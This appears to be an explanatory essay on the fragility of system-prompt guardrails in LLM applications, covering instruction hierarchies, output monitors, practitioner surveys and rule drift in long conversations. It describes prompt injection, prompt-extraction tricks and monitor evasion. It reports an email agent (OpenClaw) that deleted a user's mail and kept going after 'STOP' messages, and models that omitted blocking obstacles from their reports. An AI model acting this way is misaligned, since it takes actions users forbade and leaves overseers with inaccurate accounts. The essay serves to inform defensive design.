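# Why Practitioners Underestimate How Fragile Prompt-Based Guardrails Are

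## What a prompt-based guardrail is and why it is not enforced

A prompt-based guardrail is a rule about what a language model must or must not do that exists only as text the model reads. Most companies that offer a product built on a language model use one trained by a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in ordinary language. Most prompt-based guardrails are in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

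Suppose a shop puts a support assistant on its website. The system prompt gives the assistant a name and a tone, explains how to look up an order, and adds two rules: never promise a refund, and never reveal another customer's data. The shop's practitioners, meaning the people who build, configure or are responsible for the application, try a dozen questions, get a polite refusal wherever they wanted one, and open the assistant to the public. Whether the two rules will hold after that depends on how a model processes text and produces an answer.

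### How the rule reaches the model

The system prompt is only one of the texts the model receives. The model also receives the customer's messages, its own earlier replies, documents such as the returns policy, and the results of tools, which are functions it can call (here, an order lookup). The software around the model joins all of these into one sequence, called the context. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that special tokens mark where each message begins and which role it comes from. These role labels are also part of the input. They mark a passage as coming from the shop or from a customer, but they do not isolate the passages from each other.

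From the context the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, appends it, and the computation runs again. For an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1 \ldots y_T$, and a context $C$, the probability of the whole answer is

$$P(y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid C, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The shop's refund rule is a few words inside $C$. Adding those words changes the probabilities of possible replies, often by a lot, and may turn "I promise you'll get your money back" from a likely reply into a very unlikely one. But no step of the calculation checks a reply against the rule and blocks it if it breaks the rule. Everything else in $C$, including the customer's pleading and whatever the assistant has already said, also affects these probabilities.

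The rule can still be strong enough that nobody at the shop ever sees a breach. But its strength varies from conversation to conversation, and somebody has to measure it. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 2,000 ended in a forbidden promise, a shop with 10,000 conversations a week would make about five such promises a week, and a dozen trial questions would almost certainly have found none.

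The labels also don't determine which passages are instructions. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives the example of an email asking when a company's next model will come out. If the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the email is data to report. If the user asks the assistant to reply to new mail, the same email, with the same label, carries an implied instruction to give out the date, which may conflict with a system prompt rule against sharing project details.

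### The instruction hierarchy

Model providers try to resolve such clashes by training models to rank their instructions. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this idea in April 2024. They argued that several known attacks worked because models often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from strangers. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Under their proposed instruction hierarchy, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. A model trained this way should still follow lower-ranking instructions that are consistent with higher-ranking ones. For example, a car-sales bot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but ignore an order to sell a car for a dollar.

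OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user. The model's provider then holds the top rank, and the shop's rules may be sent as a developer message, one rank lower, even though everyone at the shop would still call them the system prompt.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a set of training tasks from OpenAI, state the hierarchy as a formal rule. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses. Take the roles in descending order of priority, and let $C_i$ be the set of responses that the instructions of the $i$-th role allow. Then

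- $B_i = B_{i-1} \cap C_i$ if that intersection contains at least one response;
- $B_i = B_{i-1}$ if it is empty.

In the shop, $B_0$ contains every reply the assistant could give. The provider's policies remove some of them, and the shop's two rules remove every reply that promises a refund or contains another customer's data. If the customer then asks for an answer in Spanish, the set shrinks to the remaining replies that are in Spanish. If the customer instead asks for written confirmation of a refund, no remaining reply contains one. The intersection is empty, so the set stays as it was and the request has no effect. A line hidden in an order note that tells the assistant to list the last five buyers' addresses has no effect for the same reason.

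The formula simplifies the situations it describes. Read literally, it treats each role's instructions as one block, so if a customer asked for Spanish and a refund promise in the same message, the request for Spanish would be dropped too. Guo and colleagues say that only the conflicting instructions drop out. The formula also works only if someone can tell which responses belong in $C_i$. For their training tasks, Guo and colleagues picked rules that a short Python program can check, such as "Output must be valid JSON", and left out tasks too ambiguous for that. A refund promise is closer to the ambiguous kind, since it is not obvious whether "I'm sure we can sort this out for you" counts as one.

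The larger gap is that nothing inside a deployed model computes $B_i$. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) write that the system prompt's precedence is "not directly programmed but learned", and conclude that it is open to both incidental errors and manipulation. Wallace and colleagues taught this precedence by example. They split requests made of compatible instructions, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across several roles and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which an attacking model writes a message meant to break the rule, a program grades the reply, and training adjusts the model based on the grade. Both methods make the model more likely to do what the formal rule prescribes. Guo and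 colleagues raised average compliance across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%, but a model trained this way still has a failure rate.

Writing the hierarchy into the prompt is a poor substitute for training the model to follow it. Wallace and colleagues tried a system message that listed the priorities and told the model to disregard attempts to override them. Training did far better, although in some tests the two together did best. A practitioner who adds "these rules take priority over anything the customer says" may therefore help the model follow the rules, but that sentence is also just text in the context, with the same standing as the rule it is meant to protect.

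A model can even reason its way to the right decision and then break the rule. Kariyappa and Suh of NVIDIA read the reasoning that models wrote before answering and sorted failures by the first step that went wrong. Some models missed the relevant instruction, some found it but misjudged its priority, and some got both right and still produced a forbidden answer. In one test, the system prompt contained a secret code and an instruction not to output it. When a user asked for the instructions in pseudocode, the model wrote in its reasoning that the secret code must not appear, but then included it in the pseudocode.

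Training on roles also makes it more important that the surrounding software labels text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that the model gives text more influence once it carries a privileged tag. If the shop's code pastes a customer's complaint into the system prompt, the model gives the complaint the shop's authority.

### Other kinds of guardrail

People use "guardrail" for controls that work in quite different ways. Four of them matter here.

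| Kind | Where the rule sits | Example in the shop | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based guardrail | Text in the context | "Never promise a refund" | Other text in the context outweighs it |
| Safety training | The model's weights | The assistant refuses to explain bomb-making, though the shop never mentioned bombs | A user finds wording that the training did not cover |
| Classifier before or after the model | A separate model that scores messages | A filter holds back replies that look like refund promises | It misses some promises and stops harmless replies |
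| Permission in code | Ordinary software | The order lookup returns only the logged-in customer's orders | The code has a bug, or the rule is one that code cannot express |

The first two are more alike than they appear in the table, since both work by shifting the probabilities of answers. They differ in who sets the rule and what an attacker has to overcome. Safety training covers what the provider chose, and a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get around that training, often contradicts no written instruction. The last two are enforced from outside the model, so they act whether or not the model follows the rule.

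Real systems blur these distinctions, most of all when the check is itself a language model. Guo and colleagues tested an output monitor in which a second instance of the same model received the hierarchy as a written policy, together with the entire conversation, and scored from 1 to 5 how well the latest reply complied. In their trials with human attackers, an attack counted as failed if the monitor flagged the reply. The blocking is therefore enforced from outside the model, but the decision to block is prompt-based, because the monitor reads its policy as text alongside text that the attacker wrote. Such a monitor is worth having, since an attacker has to get past both the model and the monitor, and fewer attacks succeeded with it in place. Some still succeeded, and because both are instances of the same model, they may well make the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy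 in frontier LLMs* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the judge models that grade answers during training are fallible.

Kariyappa and Suh's output monitor is a step further from enforcement. When it finds a violation, it sends the model written feedback, and the model rewrites its answer. Both the judgment and the consequence are text, so the monitor is entirely prompt-based, even though software runs it on every reply. Across three models, their best monitor still cut breaches of output rules by 81 to 99 percent, with smaller gains against attackers who adapted. Models seem to be much better at answering a separate, narrow question ("does this draft break the rule?") than at following the rule while doing something else.

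Some prompt-based guardrails look like controls enforced in code. Suppose the shop's lookup tool accepts any customer number, and the system prompt tells the assistant to enter only the number of the customer it is talking to. The tool is code and its calls are logged, but the rule about whose data it may return exists only as text in the prompt. The software would enforce the rule if it took the customer number from the login session instead of letting the model supply it.

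A control can be fully independent of the model and still be bad. A filter that blocks every reply containing the phrase "promise a refund" works the same way whatever the user says to the model, but it would also block "I can't promise a refund" and let through "you'll have every cent back by Friday".

### What system prompts contain

Rules like the shop's usually share the prompt with a lot of other material. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), the largest study of this so far, merged four public collections into a corpus of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. A simple keyword classifier sorted each paragraph by its main function, putting 58.0% of the words under tools and protocols, 12.4% under formatting and style, and 5.4% under safety policy. Among the 4,725 lines with emphasis markers such as NEVER or CRITICAL, rules about tool use outnumbered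 rules about harmful content by 11.4 to 1.

These figures are rough. Most of the files are leaks or reconstructions that nobody can check against the originals. In a trial on 48 paragraphs, the classifier was right about 73% of the time, and it got only four out of six for the tool and safety categories. The prompts also come from AI vendors' own products, and are probably longer and more tool-heavy than a shop's prompt. Patsakis and colleagues caution that a single sentence can be decisive for policy, so a word count cannot show how seriously a vendor takes safety or what controls it runs outside the prompt.

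The study does describe the kind of prompt in which a guardrail has to work. The average chat-assistant prompt in the corpus ran to 5,630 words, and 286 of the 407 files contained instructions to be both brief and thorough. Mu and colleagues counted any instruction with a clear pass or fail as a guardrail, and found an average of 5.1 per prompt in two public stores of custom assistants. They also added up to 20 simple if-then rules to the prompt of a text adventure game, and the pass rate of every model they tried fell toward zero, with no hostile user involved. Those were early-2025 models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and the numbers should not be applied to current ones.

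Patsakis and colleagues also looked for defensive wording and found that 35 of the 62 vendors used at least one technique against attempts to override the prompt. In most cases, this was only an instruction to keep the prompt secret. The corpus consists largely of leaked prompts, which suggests that this instruction is unreliable, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because it doesn't include prompts that stayed secret.

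### OWASP's advice

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in its top ten for language-model applications, advises that the system prompt should not be treated as a secret, "nor should it be used as a security control". Under one of its sample rules, a model must decline whenever a user asks for information about another user, which is almost exactly the shop's second rule. OWASP wants access checks to be deterministic, auditable and outside the model. It says training a behavior into the model can be effective but is no guarantee, and it prefers an independent check of the output to instructions in the prompt.

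*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, reports that the list's August 2026 edition renames that entry Hidden Context Exposure and widens it to cover everything in the context that users are not meant to see. The underlying advice is at least as strict as before. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement (2026) that security must assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what it can access and do.

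The 2026 ranking rests more on expert judgment than on measurement. A vote among practitioners counts for three quarters of it and a record of 7,714 incidents for one quarter. Invicti reports that prompt injection (smuggling hostile instructions into a model's input) would have dropped out of the top ten if only incidents had counted. OWASP attributes this to teams defending hard against prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rarer than experts fear. The advice on access checks holds either way, because code that never fetches another customer's record prevents that record from being disclosed.

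OWASP also recommends avoiding the use of system prompts to control behavior "where possible", and the shop can do this for only one of its two rules. Its software can tie every lookup to the login session, so other customers' data never enters the context. The other rule concerns refund promises, which the assistant makes in its own text. Code can stop the assistant from paying out money, but it can't block a promise without first recognizing it. The shop therefore has to rely on its written rule, perhaps backed by a classifier or judge model, and each of these has its own failure rate.

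## How confident practitioners are, and in what

The shop's refund rule fails at some rate, and the people who run the shop have some idea of what that rate is. To say that practitioners underestimate how fragile their guardrails are is to say that the actual rate is higher than they think. Testing this requires both numbers for the same rule, and the published surveys of practitioners include neither. The surveys do contain a good deal of indirect evidence, which is sometimes stronger and sometimes weaker than the headlines suggest.

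### Defining underestimation

A team underestimates the fragility of a guardrail when the failure rate it expects for a stated rule, under stated conditions, lies below the rate that a measurement finds. Write $e(r,c)$ for the rate the team expects for rule $r$ under conditions $c$, and $f(r,c)$ for the measured rate. Underestimation then means

$$e(r,c) < f(r,c)$$

The conditions include the model version, the rest of the system prompt, the length of the conversation and the kind of user. The unit has to match as well, since a rate per message is not comparable with a rate per conversation. If the shop expects one forbidden promise in 10,000 conversations and the rate in testing is one in 2,000, the shop underestimated it by a factor of five. A small gap may be noise, because any test is only a sample.

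A high failure rate alone does not show that a team underestimated the problem. A team that expects its rule to fail in 5% of conversations and finds that it fails in 3% has overestimated the problem, even if 3% is far too high for, say, a pharmacy. Similarly, a laboratory attack that breaks a rule half the time does not refute a team that expected one failure in 1,000 conversations with ordinary customers. The attack is relevant if the team's estimate was meant to cover all users. Suppose that 1% of conversations are with someone trying to break the rule, that half of those attempts succeed, and that the rule otherwise fails once in 1,000 conversations. The overall failure rate is then $0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 0.006$, six times the rate in ordinary conversations.

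The choice of test inputs can change the measured rate even more than that. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) had a model moderate posts for a student forum and a restaurant review site, then checked its decisions against four fixed sets of if-then rules, each representing a different policy. The moderator got 3.1% of posts wrong when a second model wrote typical user posts, 49.7% when the second model tried to cause failures, and 63.5% when it targeted ambiguities in the instructions. The batches were small (five posts per policy, averaged over ten runs), and moderation is a different task from keeping a promise out of a reply. Still, a team that tested only typical posts would have expected an error rate of about 3%, which was accurate for those posts but far too low for the other two kinds.

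Practitioners can also be confident in different things. The shop's owner may be confident in the prompt, and believe that the assistant will obey "never promise a refund". She may be confident in a written policy for staff, such as one that forbids them to connect the assistant to new data without approval. Or she may be confident in the whole system, which includes an order lookup tied to the login session, a limit on payouts and an employee who reads the logs. She can reasonably trust the system even if she thinks the prompt is nearly worthless, provided that the assistant cannot pay anyone and a person confirms every refund. Her answer to a survey question about whether the shop's AI is secure would therefore reveal very little about how much she trusts the prompt.

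### The vendors' surveys

Most recent figures on confidence concern agents, which are models that act through tools, and most come from companies that sell security products. The most quoted come from a survey of 202 IT and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. According to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026), 48.5% were very confident and 45.5% somewhat confident that their agents did not have more access than they needed. Only 32.7% said they give agents just the access a task requires, known as least privilege. Another 38.1% give agents broad standing access and review it periodically, and 7.9% give it but rarely or never review it. Nearly 11% give the agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, and almost 9%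 have no consistent process.

At least 61% of the sample was confident without having least-privilege access, even if every respondent who had it was also confident. Many of those people are probably too confident, and the ones who pass on an employee's full permissions to agents almost certainly are. But "somewhat confident" is a modest claim, and a firm that reviews its agents' access every quarter might be justified in making it. The two answers may also be about different agents, because TechInformed describes the access question as about new ones.

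The sample leaves out small companies. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* describes the respondents as people responsible for security, governance or IT at organizations that have at least 1,000 employees and are deploying or evaluating agents. Some respondents presumably write system prompts, but the survey did not single them out.

EMA also found that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. This combines 29% who reported measurable impact and 36% who reported a near miss that somebody caught in time. It is tempting to read 65% as a failure rate, especially under a headline like Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, but it is the share of organizations in which the thing has happened at least once. If an organization's agents take $n$ actions, and each goes out of scope with probability $p$ independently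 of the others, the chance of at least one such event is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this to 0.65 gives $p \approx 1.05/n$. That is about one in 10,000 for an organization whose agents have taken 10,000 actions, and about one in a million for one whose agents have taken a million. A team could have predicted its own rate perfectly and still be among the 65%. The 65% also includes both cases where the model disregarded its instructions and cases where somebody set a permission incorrectly.

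Randolph Barr, Cequence's chief information security officer, explained the 94% to SecureWorld by saying that, in his experience, such confidence usually reflects compliance. The company has a policy, people go through a workflow and agree to its prohibitions, and everyone assumes that following the process makes the company secure. Barr's employer sells an alternative to relying on such policies, but his explanation is plausible, and it describes how confidence in a written policy becomes confidence in a system. Another of EMA's contrasts is weaker. 92% of respondents were confident that their governance could keep pace with agentic AI, while 67.8% had seen a security or governance review delay or stop a deployment. EMA takes this as a sign that governance arrives too late, but it could equally be a sign that the reviews work.

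Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents and the interfaces they call, announced that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident involving an agent in the past twelve months. Its announcement describes a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice presidents. Claw Times, summarizing an analysis by VentureBeat, gives the sample as 919 executives and practitioners, leaves out the words "or suspected", and adds that 82% of executives believe their policies protect them from unauthorized agent actions. The 82% figure warrants some caution because it does not appear in the announcement and the sample sizes do not match. Of all these figures, it would come closest to measuring trust in written rules, but the executives could have taken "policy" to mean a document for staff, a permission in code or a paragraph in a system prompt.

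Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report 2026* (2026) is larger and includes the survey questions. It covers 1,253 cybersecurity and IT professionals and was supported by Netskope, a cloud security vendor. Asked how their organizations primarily enforce AI security policies, 31% chose "Written rules relying on user compliance". Another 23% chose real-time blocking, 20% scanning after the event, and 15% controls on the device, while 11% had no policies or did not enforce them. The users are mainly employees, such as a salesperson who might paste a customer list into a chatbot. Written rules resemble prompt-based guardrails in that both work only if the reader follows them, but the 31% measures trust in people and should not be quoted as a figure for prompts.

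In the same survey, more respondents had gained confidence in their ability to defend AI systems over the past year than had lost it. The survey's chart shows that 31% felt somewhat more confident and a further group felt significantly more confident, while 29% felt less confident. Yet the survey lists "Spending is up, but confidence is down" as a key finding, based on the 29%, which shows how a sponsor's story can shape a finding.

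Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) comes closer to meeting the definition because it compares one group's belief with another group's account of the facts. In it, 95% of executives were confident that employees use AI responsibly, while 52% of employees admitted to using AI tools without approval. Okta sells identity and access management, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, and using an unapproved tool is not always irresponsible. The executives still look too optimistic, though again about people's conduct.

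A survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes closer to measuring the difference between stating a boundary and enforcing it. Token Security, which sells access control for agents, funded the survey and helped write the questionnaire, and 418 IT and security professionals responded in January 2026. The Paypers reports that 66% had established guardrails defining what agents may do, while only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope. Another 38% require human approval at that point, which also enforces the limit from outside the agent, so the 11% figure alone understates enforcement. A further 24% only log the action, without stopping it.

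None of these figures directly measures trust in a system prompt. The sponsors all sell something that would narrow the gap they report. That affects which questions they ask and which answers they put in the headline, though it is no reason to think they made the numbers up.

### How teams build and test

Before designing their system, Lee and Kahng interviewed five practitioners, for an hour each, who worked on products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-center conversations. One had considered separate filters, but these would have added delay, so the team put its guardrails in the system prompt, which also let it respond quickly to new attacks. The same practitioner said that three developers tested the prompt for an hour or two, sending the model roughly 100 queries in total and checking the logs. If the results looked good, they finalized the prompt.

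A rule that fails on one query in 100 has a 37% chance of showing no failures in a session like that ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). If the queries were spread over ten rules, each rule got only about ten tries. Another practitioner told Lee and Kahng that what mattered in the end was "more of a gut feeling", and that review by human representatives was feasible only about once a month. Five people are too few to show how common this is. Some teams in the interviews took guardrails more seriously. Practitioners building for large companies gave high priority to tests for harmful or brand-damaging replies, and some hired outside vendors when they felt they lacked the expertise.

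*Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) reports on 26 interviews and a survey of product teams at Microsoft. The researchers emailed 12,878 people and got 332 responses, 182 of them about work with language models. One engineer described a guardrail system with three levels: the model itself, already trained to decline inappropriate questions; the metaprompt, or system prompt, with requests such as not to answer legal or medical questions; and a filter on the input and output. Nahar and colleagues cite this as a case of "a false sense of security" and regard only the filter as a real guardrail.

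That seems too strict, since training and prompts both make bad answers less likely. The danger is treating them as independent barriers. Suppose training alone lets through one forbidden request in 100, and so does the prompt alone. If the two failed independently, one request in 10,000 would get past both. But both act on the same model, and wording that defeats one may well defeat the other. If half of the requests that get past the training also get past the prompt, the combined rate is one in 200, fifty times higher. An engineer who knows how often each level fails could still be badly wrong about the combined rate if they ignore how the failures are related.

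*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest picture of how teams work. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses, collected between April and November 2025, and bases its main results on the 86 responses that described systems in production or pilot use. These systems rely heavily on prompts. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 14 used off-the-shelf models without further training, and 79% of the surveyed systems had prompts that people wrote by hand, sometimes with a model's help. Just over half of the prompts were under 500 tokens. The very long ones, some above 10,000 tokens, typically belonged to agents that serve outside clients and need extensive guardrails.

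Fifteen of the 20 teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests (comparing two versions on live traffic), user feedback and monitoring in production. In the survey, 74% used human checks, though only 31 respondents answered that question. A team can use these methods to learn which version users prefer, and a person who checks every output will catch many bad ones. But the team won't know how often its agent breaks a rule such as "never promise a refund" unless somebody counts the breaches among conversations where one was possible.

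Pan, Nahar, Lee and their colleagues did not ask teams to forecast a failure rate and then measure it, and neither did the vendors that published figures, so there is no direct test of whether practitioners underestimate fragility. The interviews support only the narrower claim that some teams settle on a prompt using methods that would miss a 1% failure rate, and have no number to check their confidence against, though they may still have guessed well.

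### Evidence that practitioners already distrust prompts

Developers interviewed at Microsoft also expressed a lot of worry. The engineer quoted at the start of the study called the language model in the team's product "a big unknown" that "keeps me up". Another said that the team had been caught off guard several times, and that there would always be edge cases in which the model reveals its own instructions. About two thirds of survey respondents reported that evaluations using language models were unreliable. All the interviewed teams released new features to small groups first and checked the results before releasing them more widely. One confident participant credited the controls around the model, including block lists, checks for prompt injection and classifiers that look for jailbreaks. The 2024 study had a response rate under 3%, so the people who answered may have been unusually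 interested in quality. Still, it shows that some experienced developers did not assume the model would follow its instructions.

Pan and colleagues go further and argue that production teams get reliability mainly from the design of the system around the model. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. One team's agent investigates incidents in read-only mode and writes reports for engineers, so it cannot change the production system even if its conclusions are wrong. Another team gives its agent the same access rights as the user it is serving. Of the surveyed agents, 52% serve the company's own employees, where mistakes do less harm and an expert is usually nearby. A team like this may know that its prompt is very fragile and have designed the system to limit the harm when the prompt fails.

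This is the best evidence against the claim, but it comes from a favorable sample. Pan and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, a Berkeley summit and an online course, and they selected systems that were already in use. Their teams also relied on both prompting and limited tools to keep agents within bounds. The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, which they expected system design to handle. That expectation is sound for an agent that can only read public documents, but less sound for the 69% of surveyed agents that retrieve confidential data, because an agent with read-only access can still repeat what it has read.

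Security staff often report low confidence in their own ability to control agents. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, for the security vendor Zenity, 16% had high confidence that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low confidence or none. Only 8% said that their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) found that 42% were not confident about securing what agents do to other systems and 30% were neutral, so at most 28% were confident. In Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of AI agents.

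EMA's 94% does not necessarily conflict with those answers, because the questions differ. EMA asked whether agents had more access than they needed, which the respondents' own organizations had set up, and its total includes people who were only somewhat confident. The Cloud Security Alliance asked about catching threats, which depends on what attackers and agents do. People can easily believe that they configured something properly and still doubt that they would notice if it went wrong. These surveys also come from security vendors or from work done for them, and vendors benefit at least as much from worried customers as from complacent ones. The sponsors' interests therefore do not explain why one survey found confidence and another found doubt.

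General worry about agents also does not show what practitioners expect of a particular rule. A security chief may worry about agents while a developer at the same company believes that one more sentence in the prompt has fixed a problem with refunds. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents, and EMA surveyed leaders who oversee them, so neither survey shows whether builders and leaders within one company agree.

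The developer's belief is partly justified, because prompts do change behavior. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two of the company's alignment tests, the new models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI found it worthwhile to add them even though it could train the models further.

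The instruction worked under favorable conditions, though. It required the model to report something it had been leaving out, and a developer using Codex normally wants to hear about a missing file. The shop's refund rule, by contrast, is a prohibition that has to hold against customers who badly want the assistant to break it. Even in Codex, the instructions reduced the omissions but did not eliminate them. A practitioner who adds a similar line can expect fewer unreported obstacles, but would still do well to have ordinary software check that the required files exist.

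## How rules weaken over long conversations

An hour or two of test queries, like the session one practitioner described to Lee and Kahng, can easily miss failures that occur only late in a conversation. A shop customer may send thirty messages about one broken kettle, and the rule against promising refunds has to hold in the last reply as well as the first.

By then the rule may have failed in several ways. In instruction drift, the rule is still in the context, but the model follows it less often than it did at the start. In compaction, the software summarizes or cuts older text to make room, and the rule can be lost, so the model no longer receives it. A model may also recite the rule correctly when asked and still break it. This recall without compliance overlaps with drift, because a model that has drifted from a rule can often still state it. The customer sees the same forbidden promise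 in every case, but the remedies differ. The shop can prevent a compaction failure by making sure the software always keeps the rule, but this doesn't help if the model already has the rule and breaks it.

### Summer Yue's inbox agent

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw work on her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and not to act until she said so. This had worked well on what she called her toy inbox, but her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction", she wrote in a post that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. The agent started clearing out her mail. Her screenshots show that she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM and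 "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 PM, while the agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

In a debate about the episode at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford said that the agent had deleted the entire inbox (Fortune, 2026). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete emails, so the extent of the damage is unclear.

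Yue herself blamed compaction. When another user suggested that the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all she could find but might have missed something. Compaction also does not explain why the agent ignored her messages telling it to stop, since those were new. Perhaps the model received them and carried on, or OpenClaw did not pass them to the model while a batch of commands was running.

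Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, an aggregator's summary, describes screenshots in which the agent acknowledges that it violated Yue's instructions and apologizes. This is weak evidence that the agent could recall the rule while breaking it. Yue's protests were probably in the context by the time it apologized, and the agent could have worked out from them which rule it had broken, even if it had no access to the rule while it was deleting the emails.

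If only the larger inbox triggered compaction, as Yue believes, her trial run could not have exposed the problem. Compaction shortens the conversation, and her instruction was part of it. Software can leave the system prompt intact and summarize everything else, so the shop's refund rule, which is in the system prompt, may be safer than Yue's rule was. An instruction an employee gives an agent halfway through a task doesn't have that protection.

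### The first measurements of drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether a chatbot keeps following its system prompt as a conversation goes on. They wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and had two copies of the same model, each with a different system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. Then they went back to each round, replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question ("What do you do in London as a tourist?"), and had a short program score the answer. For the French prompt, the program scored how likely the answer was to be in French.

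Across 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, Meta's 2023 model, gradually stopped following its system prompt, with significant drift within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it had never received and could only have picked up from the way the other chatbot wrote. Li and colleagues found drift in GPT-3.5 too. Both models are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. The method is still useful because it tests the same rule at every point in the same conversation.

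### Fifty turns

The largest recent test is much longer. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) collected 1,446 rules that people had given to chatbots in real conversations, such as "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". They invented 200 users, wrote 50 questions for each, and ran each set under seven schedules of rules, for a total of 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. The schedules cover five regimes, two of which have both a 5-turn and a 10-turn version. A judge model decided whether each reply followed every rule in force at that point.

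The table shows how many percentage points the share of fully compliant replies fell between turn 1 and turn 50. The average covers eleven models, of which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite performed best overall.

| Regime | Rules in force | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One, given in the first turn | 26 | 10.5 |
| Tuples | Three, all given in the first turn | 38 | 24 |
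| Replace | One, exchanged for a new one every 10 turns | 23 | 11.5 |
| Add | One at first, with a second and third added later | 63 | 40 |
| Everything | Up to three, added or replaced at random | 27 | 9 |

Canaverde and colleagues write these falls with a percent sign, but the figures are percentage points. A fall of 26% from 80% is therefore a fall to 54%, not to about 59%. Each regime has 200 conversations, so one conversation changes the compliance rate by half a point. In the detailed results, nearly all the falls for individual models are multiples of 0.5, which would not be the case if they were relative.

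The 63 points for the Add regime overstate the drift, because the model has to follow one rule at turn 1 and three at turn 50, which is harder even if its behavior is stable. Comparing Add with Tuples is fairer once both have three rules in force. From then on, the models did worse under Add, so they seem to have more trouble with rules that arrive one at a time.

The rate of following all three rules could fall more than the rate of following one even if the rules did not interfere with each other. Suppose a model follows any single rule in 90% of replies at the start and 64% at the end, a fall of 26 points. If it followed each of three such rules independently, it would follow all three in $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of replies at the start and $0.64^3 \approx 26\%$ at the end. That is a fall of 47 points, which is larger than the measured fall of 38 points.

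Lost text may explain some of the apparent drift. When a conversation grew too long for a model's context, the test software dropped the oldest part, which in the Single regime contains the only statement of the rule. Canaverde and colleagues saw some models reach this limit. GPT-oss-120B, whose conversations in that regime averaged 95,000 tokens, lost 35.5 points. But truncation can't explain all of the drift. Gemini's context holds more than a million tokens and it used about 34,000, yet it still lost 10.5 points. In the Everything regime, where every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns, the average drop was 27 points.

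The judge model, again GPT-oss-120B, was too strict. In a trial on answers written to follow or break a given rule, it wrongly failed 11.5% of the compliant answers and wrongly passed only 0.7% of the noncompliant ones. If it made errors at the same rates at every turn, the true average drop in compliance with a single rule is closer to 30 percentage points than the measured 26.

When Canaverde and colleagues replaced a rule with a new one, compliance returned to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, so a model can still follow instructions late in a long conversation. Compliance with the new rule then tended to fall faster than compliance had after the first turn.

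Losses varied widely between models. Gemma3-4B, a very small model, lost 54.5 points with a single rule, while GLM-4.7-Flash lost 4.5, less than the best overall model did.

### Prohibitions and requirements

The shop's refund rule is a prohibition, and prohibitions may be more fragile than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, ran 4,416 trials with 12 models in which an agent investigated a fault in a web application. In turn 2, the agent read a policy file with three requirements, such as to include the incident number INC-08453 in every response, and five prohibitions, such as never to use bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident, and a program checked the summary for breaches.

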